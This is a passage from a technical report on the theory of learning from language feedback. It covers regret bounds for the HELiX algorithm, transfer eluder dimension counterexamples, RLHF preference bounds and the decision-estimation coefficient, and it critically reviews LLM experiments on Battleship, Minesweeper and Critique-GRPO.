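Now let T = 10,000 and D = 0.05. The chance of heads is 0.50125 under one hypothesis and 0.49875 under the other. The expected number of heads in all 10,000 rounds therefore differs by only 25, half the standard deviation of 50, so even the complete record barely distinguishes the hypotheses. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most about 0.25 between them. In every round, the probability of playing b under η₁ plus the probability of playing a under η₂ is therefore at least 0.75. Each of these mistakes adds 0.05 to the regret, so over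 10,000 rounds the expected regrets under the two hypotheses add up to at least 375, and one of them is at least 187.

For general T, if D = 1/(2T^(1/4)), every learner has a regret of more than 0.18 × T^(3/4) under one of the hypotheses, however it uses the feedback.

The rate is slow because a reward difference of D shows up in the feedback only as a difference of D². If the learner saw rewards of 0 or 1 with these averages, the expected totals after 1,600 plays of a would differ by four standard deviations. With the coin, the same separation takes 640,000 rounds.

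### The faster rate for squared losses

Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues gives a regret of order √(T × log N × dim_TE), again up to logarithmic factors, when the verifier uses the squared loss and the reward is the average of a known score of the feedback. The appendix states the theorem without proof. It calls the algorithm LLF-UCB, as does the workshop abstract on ICML's *Best Paper Award Theory Track* page.

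The missing step is a lemma by Russo and Van Roy. Let G be the score, and let D now be the true reward minus the prediction of η. On one observation, the loss of η exceeds that of η∗ by

D² + 2D(G − r∗).

The noise, G − r∗, is multiplied by D, so a hypothesis that is almost right also has almost no noise in its loss difference. Over many rounds, the squared differences add up to X(η), while the noise only adds up to about √X(η). A wrong hypothesis can keep pace with η∗ through luck only while X(η) is small. The lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − p,

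L_t(η) ≥ L_t(η∗) + X(η)/2 − 4σ² log(1/p)

for all t at once, where σ measures the size of the noise. A threshold of order log N is then enough, and √(dβT) is of order √T apart from logarithms. In the coin example above, the noise is of size 1 in every round, however small the reward difference, so no such lemma holds.

Theorem 3 is of little use for rich feedback, because its verifier extracts nothing from language beyond a noisy reward.

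### When the true hypothesis never has a loss

The rate is also √T when the true hypothesis η∗ has loss 0 in every round, and this case does cover rich feedback. Xu and colleagues describe it as the ideal case before weakening it to unbiased feedback, but they don't derive a better rate for it. The condition holds for the password with feedback on every bit and for the reasoning problem with corrected verifiers. It also allows random feedback, as with the critic who says only once in 100 rounds whether she liked the action.

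The learner can then use a stricter rule that keeps only hypotheses whose cumulative loss is exactly 0. The claim, worked out for this report, is that if H is finite, then with probability at least 1 − p, every surviving hypothesis always has total excess loss at most log(|H|/p).

Fix a hypothesis η, and let xᵢ be its expected loss in round i, given the action and everything that happened before. Since η∗ has loss 0, xᵢ is also the excess loss of η. A loss is at most 1, so η has a positive loss in round i with probability at least xᵢ. It therefore survives the round with probability at most 1 − xᵢ, which is at most e^(−xᵢ).

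Let M_t be e^(x₁ + … + x_t) if η has survived t rounds, and 0 otherwise. In each round, M is multiplied by e^(xᵢ) if η survives and drops to 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value never rises. It starts at 1. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches |H|/p with probability at most p/|H|. Over all hypotheses in H, these probabilities add up to at most p. With probability at least 1 − p, therefore, every η that has survived so far satisfies

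x₁ + … + x_t < log(|H|/p).

The rest of the proof goes through with log(|H|/p) in place of 3β. With p = 1/T,

Regret(T) ≤ 1 + 1/T + d + 2√( d × log(|H|T) × T ).

If the feedback is exact, a hypothesis with zero loss also has zero excess, and the counting argument for noiseless rewards applies. The regret is then at most d + 1/T.

Both cases are fast because the variance of the loss difference between a hypothesis and the truth is at most a constant times its mean. Bakhtiari and colleagues, who study visible costs, show that a threshold of order log N is enough under this condition. If η∗ always has loss 0, the constant is 1 because a number between 0 and 1 never has a variance above its mean. The constant is also 1 for a squared loss, because the variance is 4D² times the variance of the score, which is at most 1/4 for a score between 0 and 1. The argument of Bakhtiari and colleagues should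 carry over to verifier losses, and unlike the zero-loss rule, it handles infinite sets of hypotheses.

### A 20-bit password in 10,000 rounds

The constants in these bounds are large. For the 20-bit password with feedback on every bit, T = 10,000 and p = 1/T, the formula for the general threshold gives β = 924. The dimension is 1 with the all-or-nothing verifier and 20 with the verifier that returns the fraction of inconsistent bits.

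| | All-or-nothing verifier | Fraction of inconsistent bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 1 | 20 |
| Leading term of the general bound | 10,500 | 47,000 |
| Highest possible regret of HELiX with the general threshold | 66 | 10,000 |
| Leading term of the zero-loss bound | 960 | 4,300 |
| Highest possible regret with the zero-loss rule | 1 | 1 |

A learner that never finds the password loses 10,000, so the general bound guarantees nothing with either verifier. (Using the value 1 that Xu and colleagues give for the second verifier would bring 47,000 down to 10,500, which is still too large to help.)

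With the second verifier, HELiX can do as badly as the bound allows. A password that is wrong in a single bit has a loss of 0.05 per round, whatever the learner plays. After 10,000 rounds its cumulative loss is 500, below the threshold of 924, so HELiX never discards it. All 20 such passwords allow a reward of 1, as the true one does, so if HELiX breaks ties badly, it plays a wrong string in every round, even though the first message contained the answer. With the all-or-nothing verifier, a wrong password loses 1 per round, and its cumulative loss exceeds the threshold after 66 rounds.

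The variance condition doesn't help at this length. With the constants of Bakhtiari and colleagues, it would give a threshold of about 1,150, which is higher than 924. It helps only over longer runs, because its threshold grows with log T while the general threshold grows with √T.

### Errors in the verifier and the reward mapping

Systematic misreadings weaken the general bound. Xu and colleagues state that if the expected loss of the true hypothesis can be up to Δ above the lowest achievable loss, the regret bound gains a term that is linear in T and of order √Δ. They omit the derivation, which is short.

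Over T rounds, the bias can add ΔT to the cumulative loss of η∗. To be sure of keeping η∗, the learner has to raise its threshold by that amount. Replacing β by β + ΔT in the regret bound adds at most

2√(3d × ΔT × T) = 2√3 × T√(dΔ).

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, T√(dΔ) is about 0.3T. The constant 2√3 raises the term to 1.1T, so the bound is vacuous. To keep the term below 0.05T, the bias must be at most about 0.00002. The square root arises for the same reason as the slow rate in the coin example. A reward difference of 0.1 may produce an excess loss of only 0.01, and a bias of 0.01 can hide that excess completely.

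The zero-loss rule is much more fragile because a single misreading that gives η∗ a positive loss eliminates it for good. If the verifier misreads one comment in 1,000 at random, η∗ has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The general threshold tolerates such errors easily, but that tolerance makes it very slow on the password.

Errors in the reward mapping add less regret. If the learner's mapping is off by at most δ for every hypothesis and action, it may underestimate the best action by δ and overestimate another by δ, so the error adds at most 2δ to the regret of an optimistic choice. A consensus action may likewise be up to 2δ worse than the best one. The total increase is at most 2δT, regardless of the dimension. With δ = 0.01, that is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds.

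### "No harder" than learning from reward

Xu and colleagues base their claim that discriminative problems are no harder on Proposition 1, which compares only dimensions. The regret also has other factors, which give a rate of √T with visible rewards and T^(3/4) with a general verifier. Ignoring logarithms, halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds with visible rewards and 16 times as many with a general verifier.

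The coin example shows that this isn't only a weakness of the bound. Its feedback is discriminative with C_F = 1, and both dimensions are 1, so it meets every condition of the proposition without any rescaling. Yet every learner has regret of order T^(3/4) in the worst case, while a learner that saw the rewards would have regret of at most order √T.

Xu and colleagues support their conclusion by saying that one could extract a numerical reward from the feedback and run a standard optimistic algorithm on it. That isn't possible here, because the chance of heads differs by only D² between the hypotheses. The average of a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the toss can therefore differ by at most D², while the rewards differ by D. For D = 0.05, the score would need a range of 20 to match the rewards, and its noise would grow accordingly.

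If η∗ never has a loss, the comparison does hold for regret, up to a factor that depends on C_F. Every surviving hypothesis then has a total excess of at most log(|H|T), with probability at least 1 − 1/T. By the discriminative condition, its squared reward differences add up to at most C_F log(|H|T). Let d_E be the ordinary eluder dimension with r∗ in every pair. The list argument, applied to rewards instead of losses, gives a leading term of

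2√( C_F × d_E × log(|H|T) × T ).

For a moderate C_F, this is the usual rate for visible rewards.

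## Easy problems with an infinite dimension, and other measures for hidden rewards

A small transfer eluder dimension guarantees low regret, but a large one doesn't show that a problem is hard. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* and give an example of a problem with infinite dimension that their own algorithm solves immediately. Preferences between pairs of answers also have infinite dimension under natural assumptions. Several other measures handle such cases better, though most assume the learner knows much more about the feedback.

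### Feedback that names the best action

Suppose that, whatever the learner plays, the feedback names an action with the highest reward and says nothing else about rewards. One round is then enough to find out what to do. Here is a small version, worked out for this report, with two actions and three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Reward of a | Reward of b | Feedback on either action |
|---|---|---|---|
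| η₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | "a is best" |
| η₂ | 1 | 1 | "a is best" |
| η₃ | 0.2 | 0.6 | "b is best" |

The verifier returns 0 if the named action is optimal under the hypothesis, and 1 otherwise. The feedback is the same under η₁ and η₂, so each has an excess of 0 when the other is true. But their rewards for b differ by 0.8, so b can appear in an independent sequence any number of times, and the dimension is infinite. In the reasoning problem with demonstrations, the dimension is 1 because naming the solution also fixes every reward.

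Suppose η₁ is true. Once HELiX has discarded η₃, action a is optimal under both remaining hypotheses, so the consensus step plays it from then on. Without that step, an optimistic algorithm would choose an action with the highest reward under either remaining hypothesis. That reward is 1, under η₂, where a and b tie. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of b, it loses 0.4 in every round, even though the feedback keeps indicating that a is best.

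The tie matters because an optimistic action is always optimal under some surviving hypothesis. If a were the only best action under every surviving hypothesis, an optimistic learner would play it even without the consensus step.

Xu and colleagues say that HELiX solves such problems in one step. That is true if it discards a hypothesis after a single contradiction, but it takes longer with the general threshold, which allows for noise. With that threshold, for ten actions without ties and T = 10,000, HELiX keeps a hypothesis with the wrong best action until round 41.

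The dimension is infinite because it counts uncertainty about rewards even when that uncertainty has no effect on which action is best. A learner that plays action a forever never finds out whether its reward is 0.6 or 1, so the width at a stays at 0.4. The regret proof bounds regret by width, so in this problem it bounds a regret of 0 by 0.4.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the true difficulty of learning from language feedback may lie between identifying the rewards and learning to act optimally. They leave open how to refine the dimension into a lower bound on regret.

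### Preferences and shifted rewards

Many people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, the learner therefore gets comparisons. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

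Adding the same constant to every reward leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can identify the rewards only up to a constant (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*).

This makes the transfer eluder dimension infinite for any set of hypotheses that contains such a shift. Suppose the learner plays a pair of answers in each round and receives their average reward. One hypothesis gives three answers the rewards 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Both generate the same comparisons, so unbiased feedback requires each to have an excess of 0 when the other is true. But they differ by 0.3 on the reward of every pair, so at any scale below 0.3 the learner can repeat one pair forever without making its reward dependent. The third answer is best by the same margin under both hypotheses,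 so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart.

Removing the shifts would not be enough to make HELiX work here. An optimistic learner chooses the pair with the highest average reward, so it plays two copies of the answer it considers best. Comparing an answer with itself gives a coin toss under every hypothesis, so the learner never finds out if it chose the wrong answer.

Both problems disappear if the learner always compares its answer with one fixed reference answer and the hypotheses give rewards relative to that answer. Suppose the verifier returns the squared difference between the label (1 if the person prefers the learner's answer, 0 if not) and the predicted probability. The excess is the squared difference between two predicted probabilities. For reward differences between −1 and 1, the slope of σ is at least 0.196, so the feedback is discriminative with C_F at most about 26.

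The theory of RLHF does something similar. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, base their eluder dimension on reward differences. Leaving out the prompt, they define for two reward functions R₁ and R₂

Δ(a, b) = (R₁(a) − R₁(b)) − (R₂(a) − R₂(b)).

Any constant added to R₁ or R₂ cancels. The uncertainty about a new pair is the largest value, over all R₁ and R₂, of

Δ(new pair) / √( ξ + Σ Δ(past pair)² ),

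where ξ is a positive constant and the sum runs over the past pairs. To get the dimension d, they cap each squared uncertainty at 1, add them up over T rounds, and take the largest total that any sequence of pairs can produce. Their learner draws one answer from its current policy and the other from its previous policy.

For N possible reward functions, their regret bound is of order d × log(NT), up to constants that depend on the objective. They call this logarithmic regret, but for linear rewards their bound on d is itself of order log T, so the regret bound grows like (log T)².

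Even (log T)² is far below √T, but Wu and colleagues measure regret on a different objective, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model. With this penalty, a small error in the estimated reward adds only about its square to the regret. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh get slow growth from squared widths for much the same reason.

Shi and colleagues instead use the eluder dimension of the preference probabilities. In each of K episodes, M sources, such as annotators or reward models, compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source may be biased, but its probabilities can deviate from the true ones by at most ω in total. If the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret is at most of order

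√( d × K × log N / M ) + dω,

up to logarithmic factors and a small approximation error. Here d is the eluder dimension of the differences between possible preference functions, and N is their covering number. If the learner also has to learn how the environment works, there is another term of order √K, which extra annotators don't reduce.

They also prove that no learner can guarantee less than the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. To prove the bound for ω, they use two actions, one of which beats the reference slightly more often than the other, and sources that toss fair coins regardless of which action is better, so the learner is in the same position as with random text.

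The regret in this bound is the loss in the probability of beating the reference, and that probability can rank policies differently from their average reward. Suppose the reference always earns 0. A policy that always earns 0.5 wins 62.2% of comparisons. A policy that earns 1 with probability 0.52 and 0 otherwise wins 62.0%, although its average reward is higher. So the problem is learnable from comparisons partly because of how regret is defined.

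Some preferences don't fit any reward function, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, allow such cycles and compare the learner with the equilibrium of a game between two policies. They prove that regret grows like (log T)² with a penalty similar to the one above and sufficiently varied features.

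### A reward that the learner has to decode

In interaction-grounded learning, the setting with the prosthetic arm, the learner has to work out how the feedback encodes the reward. Not knowing this encoding can by itself make the transfer eluder dimension infinite.

Suppose there are ten buttons. One is good and has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. The good button produces one of two signals, x or y, and the rest all produce the other. The learner doesn't know which button is good or which signal means success, so there are 20 hypotheses. If button 1 produces x, it may be good, with x meaning success, or button 2 may be good, with y meaning success. Button 1 has reward 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, but both predict that it produces x, so pressing it again can't distinguish them. An optimistic learner with unlucky tie-breaking therefore presses button 1 forever.

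A learner can tell these hypotheses apart by pressing the other eight buttons. Xie and colleagues assume that random presses usually fail, so the rare signal must mean success. A learner that tries the buttons in order therefore presses at most nine bad ones.

### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring gives the learner more knowledge at the start than LLF does. In each round, the environment picks an outcome that the learner doesn't see. One table gives the reward for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the signal. The learner knows both tables but sees only the signal. It can therefore work out in advance which actions are informative, which a learner in LLF can't do.

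With finitely many actions and outcomes, every such game belongs to one of four classes. The classes differ in how the worst-case regret of the best learner grows, up to logarithmic factors:

| Growth of regret | What the signals reveal |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing is needed, since one action is optimal whatever happens |
| √T | The signals of the competing actions show which of them is better |
| T^(2/3) | The learner has to play some other, worse action to find out |
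| T | No action reveals which one is best |

A small game worked out for this report shows that optimism fails in the T^(2/3) class. A coin lands heads with probability 0.51 under one hypothesis and 0.49 under the other. The learner can call heads or tails, which earns 1 if the call is right but produces no signal, or it can look at the coin, which earns 0 and shows the result.

Looking is never the best action, so an optimistic algorithm never chooses it. HELiX may look in the first round, when its action is random, but a single toss isn't enough to discard either hypothesis. After that it only makes calls, and if it settles on the wrong side, it loses 0.02 per round, or 1,250 over 62,500 rounds.

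Other learners can do better, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a learner looks at most 625 times on average when the coin favours heads. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most about 0.5 between the two hypotheses. So in every round, the probability of not calling heads when heads is favoured and the probability of calling heads when tails is favoured add up to at least about 0.5. Each of these mistakes adds at least 0.02 to the regret, so the expected regrets under the two hypotheses add up to at least about 625, and one of them is at least about 312. If the learner looks more than 625 times on average when the coin favours heads, the looks alone add more than 312 to its expected regret, since each look adds 0.51.

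For general T, a bias of (16T)^(−1/3) away from one half gives a lower bound on regret of about 0.2 × T^(2/3). A learner that looks T^(2/3) times and then always calls the side it saw more often has regret of at most about 1.6 × T^(2/3), whatever the bias. The optimal regret therefore grows as T^(2/3), up to a constant factor.

### Exploring without optimism

A learner with only a verifier can use the same strategy if it has few enough actions. It keeps HELiX's rules for discarding hypotheses and playing a consensus action, but replaces the optimistic step with playing all K actions in turn. We worked out the following bound for this report.

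Let a∗ be a best action, and consider the hypotheses under which a∗ is not optimal. Let x be the smallest total excess that any of them has when the learner plays every action once. After t rounds, such a hypothesis has a total excess of about tx/K. If it has survived, this is at most 2β_t, as in the regret proof. The threshold β_t is about √(2tL), where L is the logarithm in the formula for the threshold. Therefore

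tx/K ≤ 2√(2tL), so t ≤ 8K²L/x².

After that many rounds, a∗ is optimal under every surviving hypothesis, so the learner plays a consensus action and has no further regret. The small chance of discarding the true hypothesis adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

This bound distinguishes problems that all have an infinite transfer eluder dimension. x is 1 for the critic who answers "thanks" to action a but reveals the truth about a when the learner plays b, and 2 for the ten buttons. If the critic only says "thanks", x is 0 and the bound is infinite, as it should be. Shifting the rewards also doesn't change the bound, because shifted hypotheses have the same best action.

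The drawback of this bound is its factor of K². For a 20-bit password with feedback on every bit, K is more than a million and the bound is useless, while the transfer eluder dimension is at most 20. A measure that worked well on both kinds of problem would have to account for which actions are worth trying as well as what the learner still needs to know.

### Information about the best action

One candidate measure is how much information the feedback gives about the best action. Xu and colleagues suggest this for future work and cite Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*.

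The basic idea is short enough to derive here. Start with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis, and let A∗ be the best action, which is random because the hypothesis is. Let Iₜ be the mutual information between A∗ and what happens in round t, that is, the expected fall in the entropy of A∗. The *information ratio* of the round is its squared expected regret divided by Iₜ. If the ratio is never above Γ, then

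Regret(T) ≤ Σₜ √(Γ Iₜ) ≤ √( Γ × T × Σₜ Iₜ ) ≤ √( Γ × T × log K ).

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because the learner can't gain more information about A∗ than its initial entropy, which is at most log K for K actions.

When the feedback reveals the best action, the learner gains all of this information in one round. The ratio doesn't include the learner's remaining uncertainty about the rewards.

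For the coin with the option to look, the ratio has to use the cube of the expected regret. If this cube is at most Γ Iₜ in every round, Hölder's inequality gives total regret of at most (Γ log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Let D be the coin's bias away from one half, and let w be the learner's current probability that the coin favours heads. The better call then has an expected regret of s = 2D × min(w, 1 − w). By Pinsker's inequality, a look provides information of at least 8D²w(1 − w), which is at least 2s². Suppose the learner looks with probability s and otherwise makes the better call. Its expected regret in that round is at most 2s and its expected information is at least 2s³, so the cubed ratio is at most 8s³/2s³ = 4. Only two actions can be best, so log 2 replaces log K and total regret is at most about 1.4 × T^(2/3), which is the optimal rate in T.

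These bounds hold on average over the prior. Under mild conditions, a minimax theorem can turn a bound that holds for every prior into a worst-case guarantee. But to update its probabilities, the learner has to know how likely each piece of feedback is under each hypothesis, and LLF was designed to avoid that assumption.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

A measure with a matching kind of lower bound comes from game theory. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies algorithms that search for an equilibrium of an unknown game. Such an algorithm sees every player's payoff, but not how much each player could gain by acting differently, so its distance from equilibrium is in effect a hidden reward. The paper also proves the converse, that any problem with a hidden reward can be turned into a two-player game with visible payoffs, if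 the game is so large that finding the informative payoffs would take too long.

The learner explores for T rounds and then makes one final choice, and only the loss of that choice counts. Each model M specifies a reward function and, for every action a, a feedback distribution M(a). The learner knows the set of possible models.

To compare two feedback distributions P and Q, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))², with o running over the possible feedback. For a reference model M₀, which stands for the learner's current estimate, the *decision-estimation coefficient* at scale ε is

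min over p, q of max over M of E[loss of a under M, with a drawn from p],

where M runs over the models with E[H²(M(a), M₀(a))] ≤ ε² when a is drawn from q.

The learner explores with q and makes its final choice with p. Models within ε of the estimate still fit the data, so p has to do well under all of them. The coefficient of the whole problem, dec(ε), is the largest coefficient over all reference models. A reference model may be a mixture of possible models.

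For N models, the learner can achieve a final loss of at most about dec(ε), with ε of order √(log N / T). Every learner has a final loss of at least order dec(ε) under some model, but at a smaller ε, the largest for which ε²T is at most about dec(ε). If dec(ε) = ε√C for some constant C, then up to logarithmic factors the upper bound is √(C log N / T) and the lower bound is C/T.

This gap is roughly quadratic, and Foster and colleagues show that it can't be closed in the usual way. They construct two problems with coefficients of about ε, but the best final loss falls like 1/√T in one and (log T)/T in the other. They also prove more generally that no measure that depends only on the reward functions and the pairwise distances between models can determine the correct rate in every problem. With visible rewards, the upper bound is correct up to log N and other logarithmic factors.

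When the feedback reveals the best action, the coefficient dec(ε) is 0 for ε up to 0.76. If a model is within a Hellinger distance of 0.76 of the estimate, the estimate must give more than half of its probability to that model's best action. Only one action can have more than half, so all models within that distance have the same best action, and the learner can choose it.

For the coin that the learner can look at, dec(ε) is at most 2ε, because the learner can use all its exploration to look. The learner's final loss therefore falls like 1/√T. Regret grows like T^(2/3) rather than √T, because the looks also count towards regret.

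The lower bound also applies to LLF, because a learner that knows all the feedback distributions can do anything that a learner with only a verifier can do. A learner with regret R over T rounds can choose one of its past actions at random for an average final loss of R/T, so its regret must be at least T times the lower bound on the final loss. When dec(ε) = ε√C, this only shows that regret is at least of order C, however long the learner plays. The bound also can't account for the information a coarse verifier discards, because it depends only on the feedback distributions.

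The following table compares what each approach requires and what its bounds cover.

| Measure or method | What the learner knows about the feedback | Bounds | What the bounds cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer eluder dimension | Verifier only | Upper | Regret |
| Playing all actions in turn | Verifier only | Upper | Regret |
| Eluder dimension of reward differences (Wu and colleagues) | How reward differences determine preferences | Upper | Regret on a penalised objective |
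| Eluder dimension of preference probabilities (Shi and colleagues) | How reward differences determine preferences | Upper, with a separate worst-case lower bound | Regret in the probability of beating a reference |
| Classes of partial monitoring games | Full table of signals | Both | Regret |
| Information ratio | Feedback distribution under every hypothesis, and a prior | Upper | Regret |
| Decision-estimation coefficient (Foster and colleagues) | Feedback distribution under every hypothesis | Both, with a gap that is at most about quadratic | Final choice |

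## Tests and uses with language models

HELiX can't check every hypothesis when a hypothesis can be any text about a problem. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the algorithm's steps with calls to a language model in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, and test the result on two games. Other researchers have since used the transfer eluder dimension to explain why written feedback helps in training language models.

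### HELiX with three hypotheses

In each turn, the model reads the history and, in one call, writes N hypotheses and an action for each (N = 3 in the experiments). A second model, which may be the same one, then scores every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1. If some action has the highest score under every hypothesis, HELiX plays it as the consensus action. Otherwise, it plays the action with the highest score under any hypothesis and breaks ties in favour of hypotheses and actions that the model wrote earlier.

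This version has no separate verifier. Xu and colleagues rely on the model to write only hypotheses that fit the feedback, and say that also asking for explicit losses takes more calls and usually rules out no additional hypotheses. The model also writes new hypotheses every turn, so one that disappears can come back, which can't happen in the theoretical version.

In this example from Battleship, the actions are cells to fire at. The third row comes from a published transcript, in which the hypothesis is that a ship lies near A5. The other scores are made up.

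| Hypothesis | E2 | E5 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Each row has a different best action, so there is no consensus. The highest score, 1.0, appears twice. E2 belongs to the earlier hypothesis, so HELiX fires there.

In the next matrix, which is entirely made up, E5 has the highest score in every row, alone or tied:

| Hypothesis | E2 | E5 | A5 |
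|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

HELiX therefore fires at E5. Without the consensus step, it would fire at E2, the first action with a score of 1.0, even though E2 does badly under the other two hypotheses.

For any given matrix, the consensus step matters only when there is a tie. A consensus action has the highest score in the row that contains the highest score in the whole matrix, so the exploration step could always choose it too.

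Ties are probably common. Xu and colleagues note that the scores on the diagonal are close to 1, because each action came from its own hypothesis. If they were all exactly 1, the exploration step would always play the first action on the list, and the scoring would matter only if there was a consensus. The ties are partly due to the scoring prompt, which asks whether an action is "aligned with the hypothesis". In the theory, the score is the reward that the action would earn if the hypothesis were true. A cautious guess and a bold one can both match their hypotheses perfectly, so the prompt's score provides little basis for choosing the more optimistic one.

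Some hypotheses also fit every action. Under "fire a shot anywhere on the map", every cell scores about 1. Xu and colleagues therefore test a variant that breaks ties in the exploration step by advantage, which is the score a hypothesis gives its own action minus the average score it gives some random actions requested from the model. "Fire anywhere" has an advantage of about 0. If "fire along the edge" gives its own action a score of 1 and the random ones an average of 0.3, its advantage is 0.7, so the variant chooses the edge. This favors specific hypotheses, which may still be unlikely or lead to low reward.

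### Battleship and Minesweeper

In the Battleship task, the agent has 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships. After each shot, it learns whether it hit a ship and how long that ship is, and sees a map of all its shots. The hidden reward for hitting a ship without sinking it is 0.5. In Minesweeper, the agent has 20 turns to uncover all the safe cells and sees the partly revealed board after each move. The reward is 0.2 for uncovering a safe cell, 1 for solving the board, and −0.2 for an invalid move.

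Xu and colleagues ran both games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024), using 20 maps for Battleship. They compared HELiX with a version without the consensus step and with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes one hypothesis and one action, then plays that action. They report the results as curves of cumulative reward. HELiX did better than both alternatives in both games, with a large lead over chain-of-thought in Minesweeper, but the variant with random actions did even better than HELiX.

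The consensus step can only break ties, so HELiX's lead over the version without that step must start with turns when several actions tied for the highest score. This lead is evidence for choosing an action that does well under all three hypotheses, rather than for optimism.

HELiX also costs more:

| | Battleship, tokens | Relative cost | Minesweeper, tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
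| Chain-of-thought | 698,873 | 1 | 553,389 | 1 |
| HELiX without the consensus step | 3,151,173 | 4.51 | 2,538,838 | 4.59 |
| HELiX | 2,812,856 | 4.02 | 2,064,156 | 3.73 |

Xu and colleagues expected up to nine times the baseline, with one call for each entry of the matrix, and attribute the lower figure to better exploration, which ends games sooner. But their scoring prompt asks for the scores of all three actions at once, so a turn takes only four calls, one to write the hypotheses and three to score them. That alone would explain a factor of about four. Comparing the two versions of HELiX gives better evidence of shorter games, because both make the same calls per turn and the full version uses 11% fewer tokens in Battleship and 19% fewer in Minesweeper.

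The chain-of-thought baseline used only about a quarter of the tokens, so some of its disadvantage may come from less computation. A fairer comparison would give it four attempts per turn and a vote. Extra tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because the version without the consensus step used the most tokens and still did worse than HELiX.

Xu and colleagues liken chain-of-thought prompting to a greedy learner that picks a hypothesis with the lowest cumulative loss and plays the best action under that hypothesis. They conjecture that this learner has no regret guarantee in general, and the greedy learner in the opening bandit example shows that they are right. If the feedback is the reward, the verifier uses the squared loss and every combination of average rewards is a hypothesis, then the hypothesis with the lowest loss predicts each action's average reward so far. The two learners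 then behave the same way once they have tried every action.

### Where the games depart from the theory

The regret theorem doesn't apply to either game because its formal setting assumes that the best action never changes. In both games, a cell is worth choosing only once, so the best action changes from turn to turn. Xu and colleagues' extension to changing situations requires that the situations arise independently of the learner's actions, but the state of a Battleship board depends on where the agent has fired.

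The theorem would not give a useful bound over 20 turns anyway. Even with only two hypotheses and a transfer eluder dimension of 1, the leading term of the bound is about 71, while a learner can lose at most 20. Xu and colleagues also did not estimate the dimension for either game or fit a rate to the regret.

The reward is also only weakly hidden. The agent doesn't know that a hit is worth 0.5 points, but the feedback always tells it whether it has hit a ship. The games therefore don't test how HELiX performs when the feedback on an action doesn't determine that action's reward, which is when the transfer eluder dimension becomes infinite.

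Xu and colleagues checked the theory's assumption of unbiased feedback by going through ten Battleship games by hand and recording whether the hypotheses in each turn included the true one. They did in 95.98% of all turns, or 96.26% when each game counts equally. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the assumption, since an unbiased verifier should rarely eliminate the true hypothesis.

The share of false hypotheses that the model drops matters just as much as how often it keeps the true one, because a verifier that never objected to anything would keep the true hypothesis in every turn and teach the learner nothing. Even an independent 4% chance of losing the true hypothesis each turn would make the theoretical algorithm lose it for good in about 56% of 20-turn games. The language-model version avoids permanent loss only because it writes new hypotheses every turn.

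The published transcripts also make it doubtful that "the true hypothesis" means the same thing here as in the theory, where it determines every reward. The sampled hypotheses are usually about one ship and where to fire next. Some don't fit the feedback. In one transcript, the model writes that it has hit a five-cell ship at A3, A4 and A5, and then that the ship may extend down the board. Ships in Battleship are straight, so the hits rule that out.

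### Critique-GRPO

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, ICML version) describes Critique-GRPO, which builds on a standard training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a problem, gives each a numerical reward, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. When all the first answers are wrong, Critique-GRPO shows the model a critique of each one and asks for a revision. It then trains the model on the first answers and some of the revisions, preferably correct ones.

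They reuse the reasoning problem with L steps and n options per step, where finding the solution takes on the order of n^L attempts with only a reward, nL with feedback that locates the first error, and L with feedback that corrects it. They conclude that a model with critiques is far more likely to find the solution than one with only a reward when the budget of M revisions is much larger than nL but much smaller than n^L.

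The two lower figures hold only for the dimension at the true hypothesis. They also assume a new critique after every attempt, and the exponential saving comes from this repetition. Critique-GRPO instead gives one critique per answer and then asks for a revision. In the example with five steps and ten options per step, suppose the critique locates the first error in step 1, which is where it falls for 90% of random guesses. Then 90,000 of the 100,000 candidates remain. A learner that guesses 1,000 different revisions from these finds the solution with probability 1.1%, compared with 1% for 1,000 guesses without a critique. With a new critique after each attempt, it would need at most 46 attempts.

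Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique: one that only marks the solution as incorrect, one that also gives the correct final answer, and one that goes through the solution step by step. They first gave these critiques to a trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, on problems it had failed in all four attempts. They then trained the original model with each kind and tested it on eight sets of mathematical, scientific and general problems.

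| Critique | Failed problems that the model then solved | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (best result with numerical rewards only) | – | 42.66% |
| "Incorrect" | 7.05% | 44.62% |
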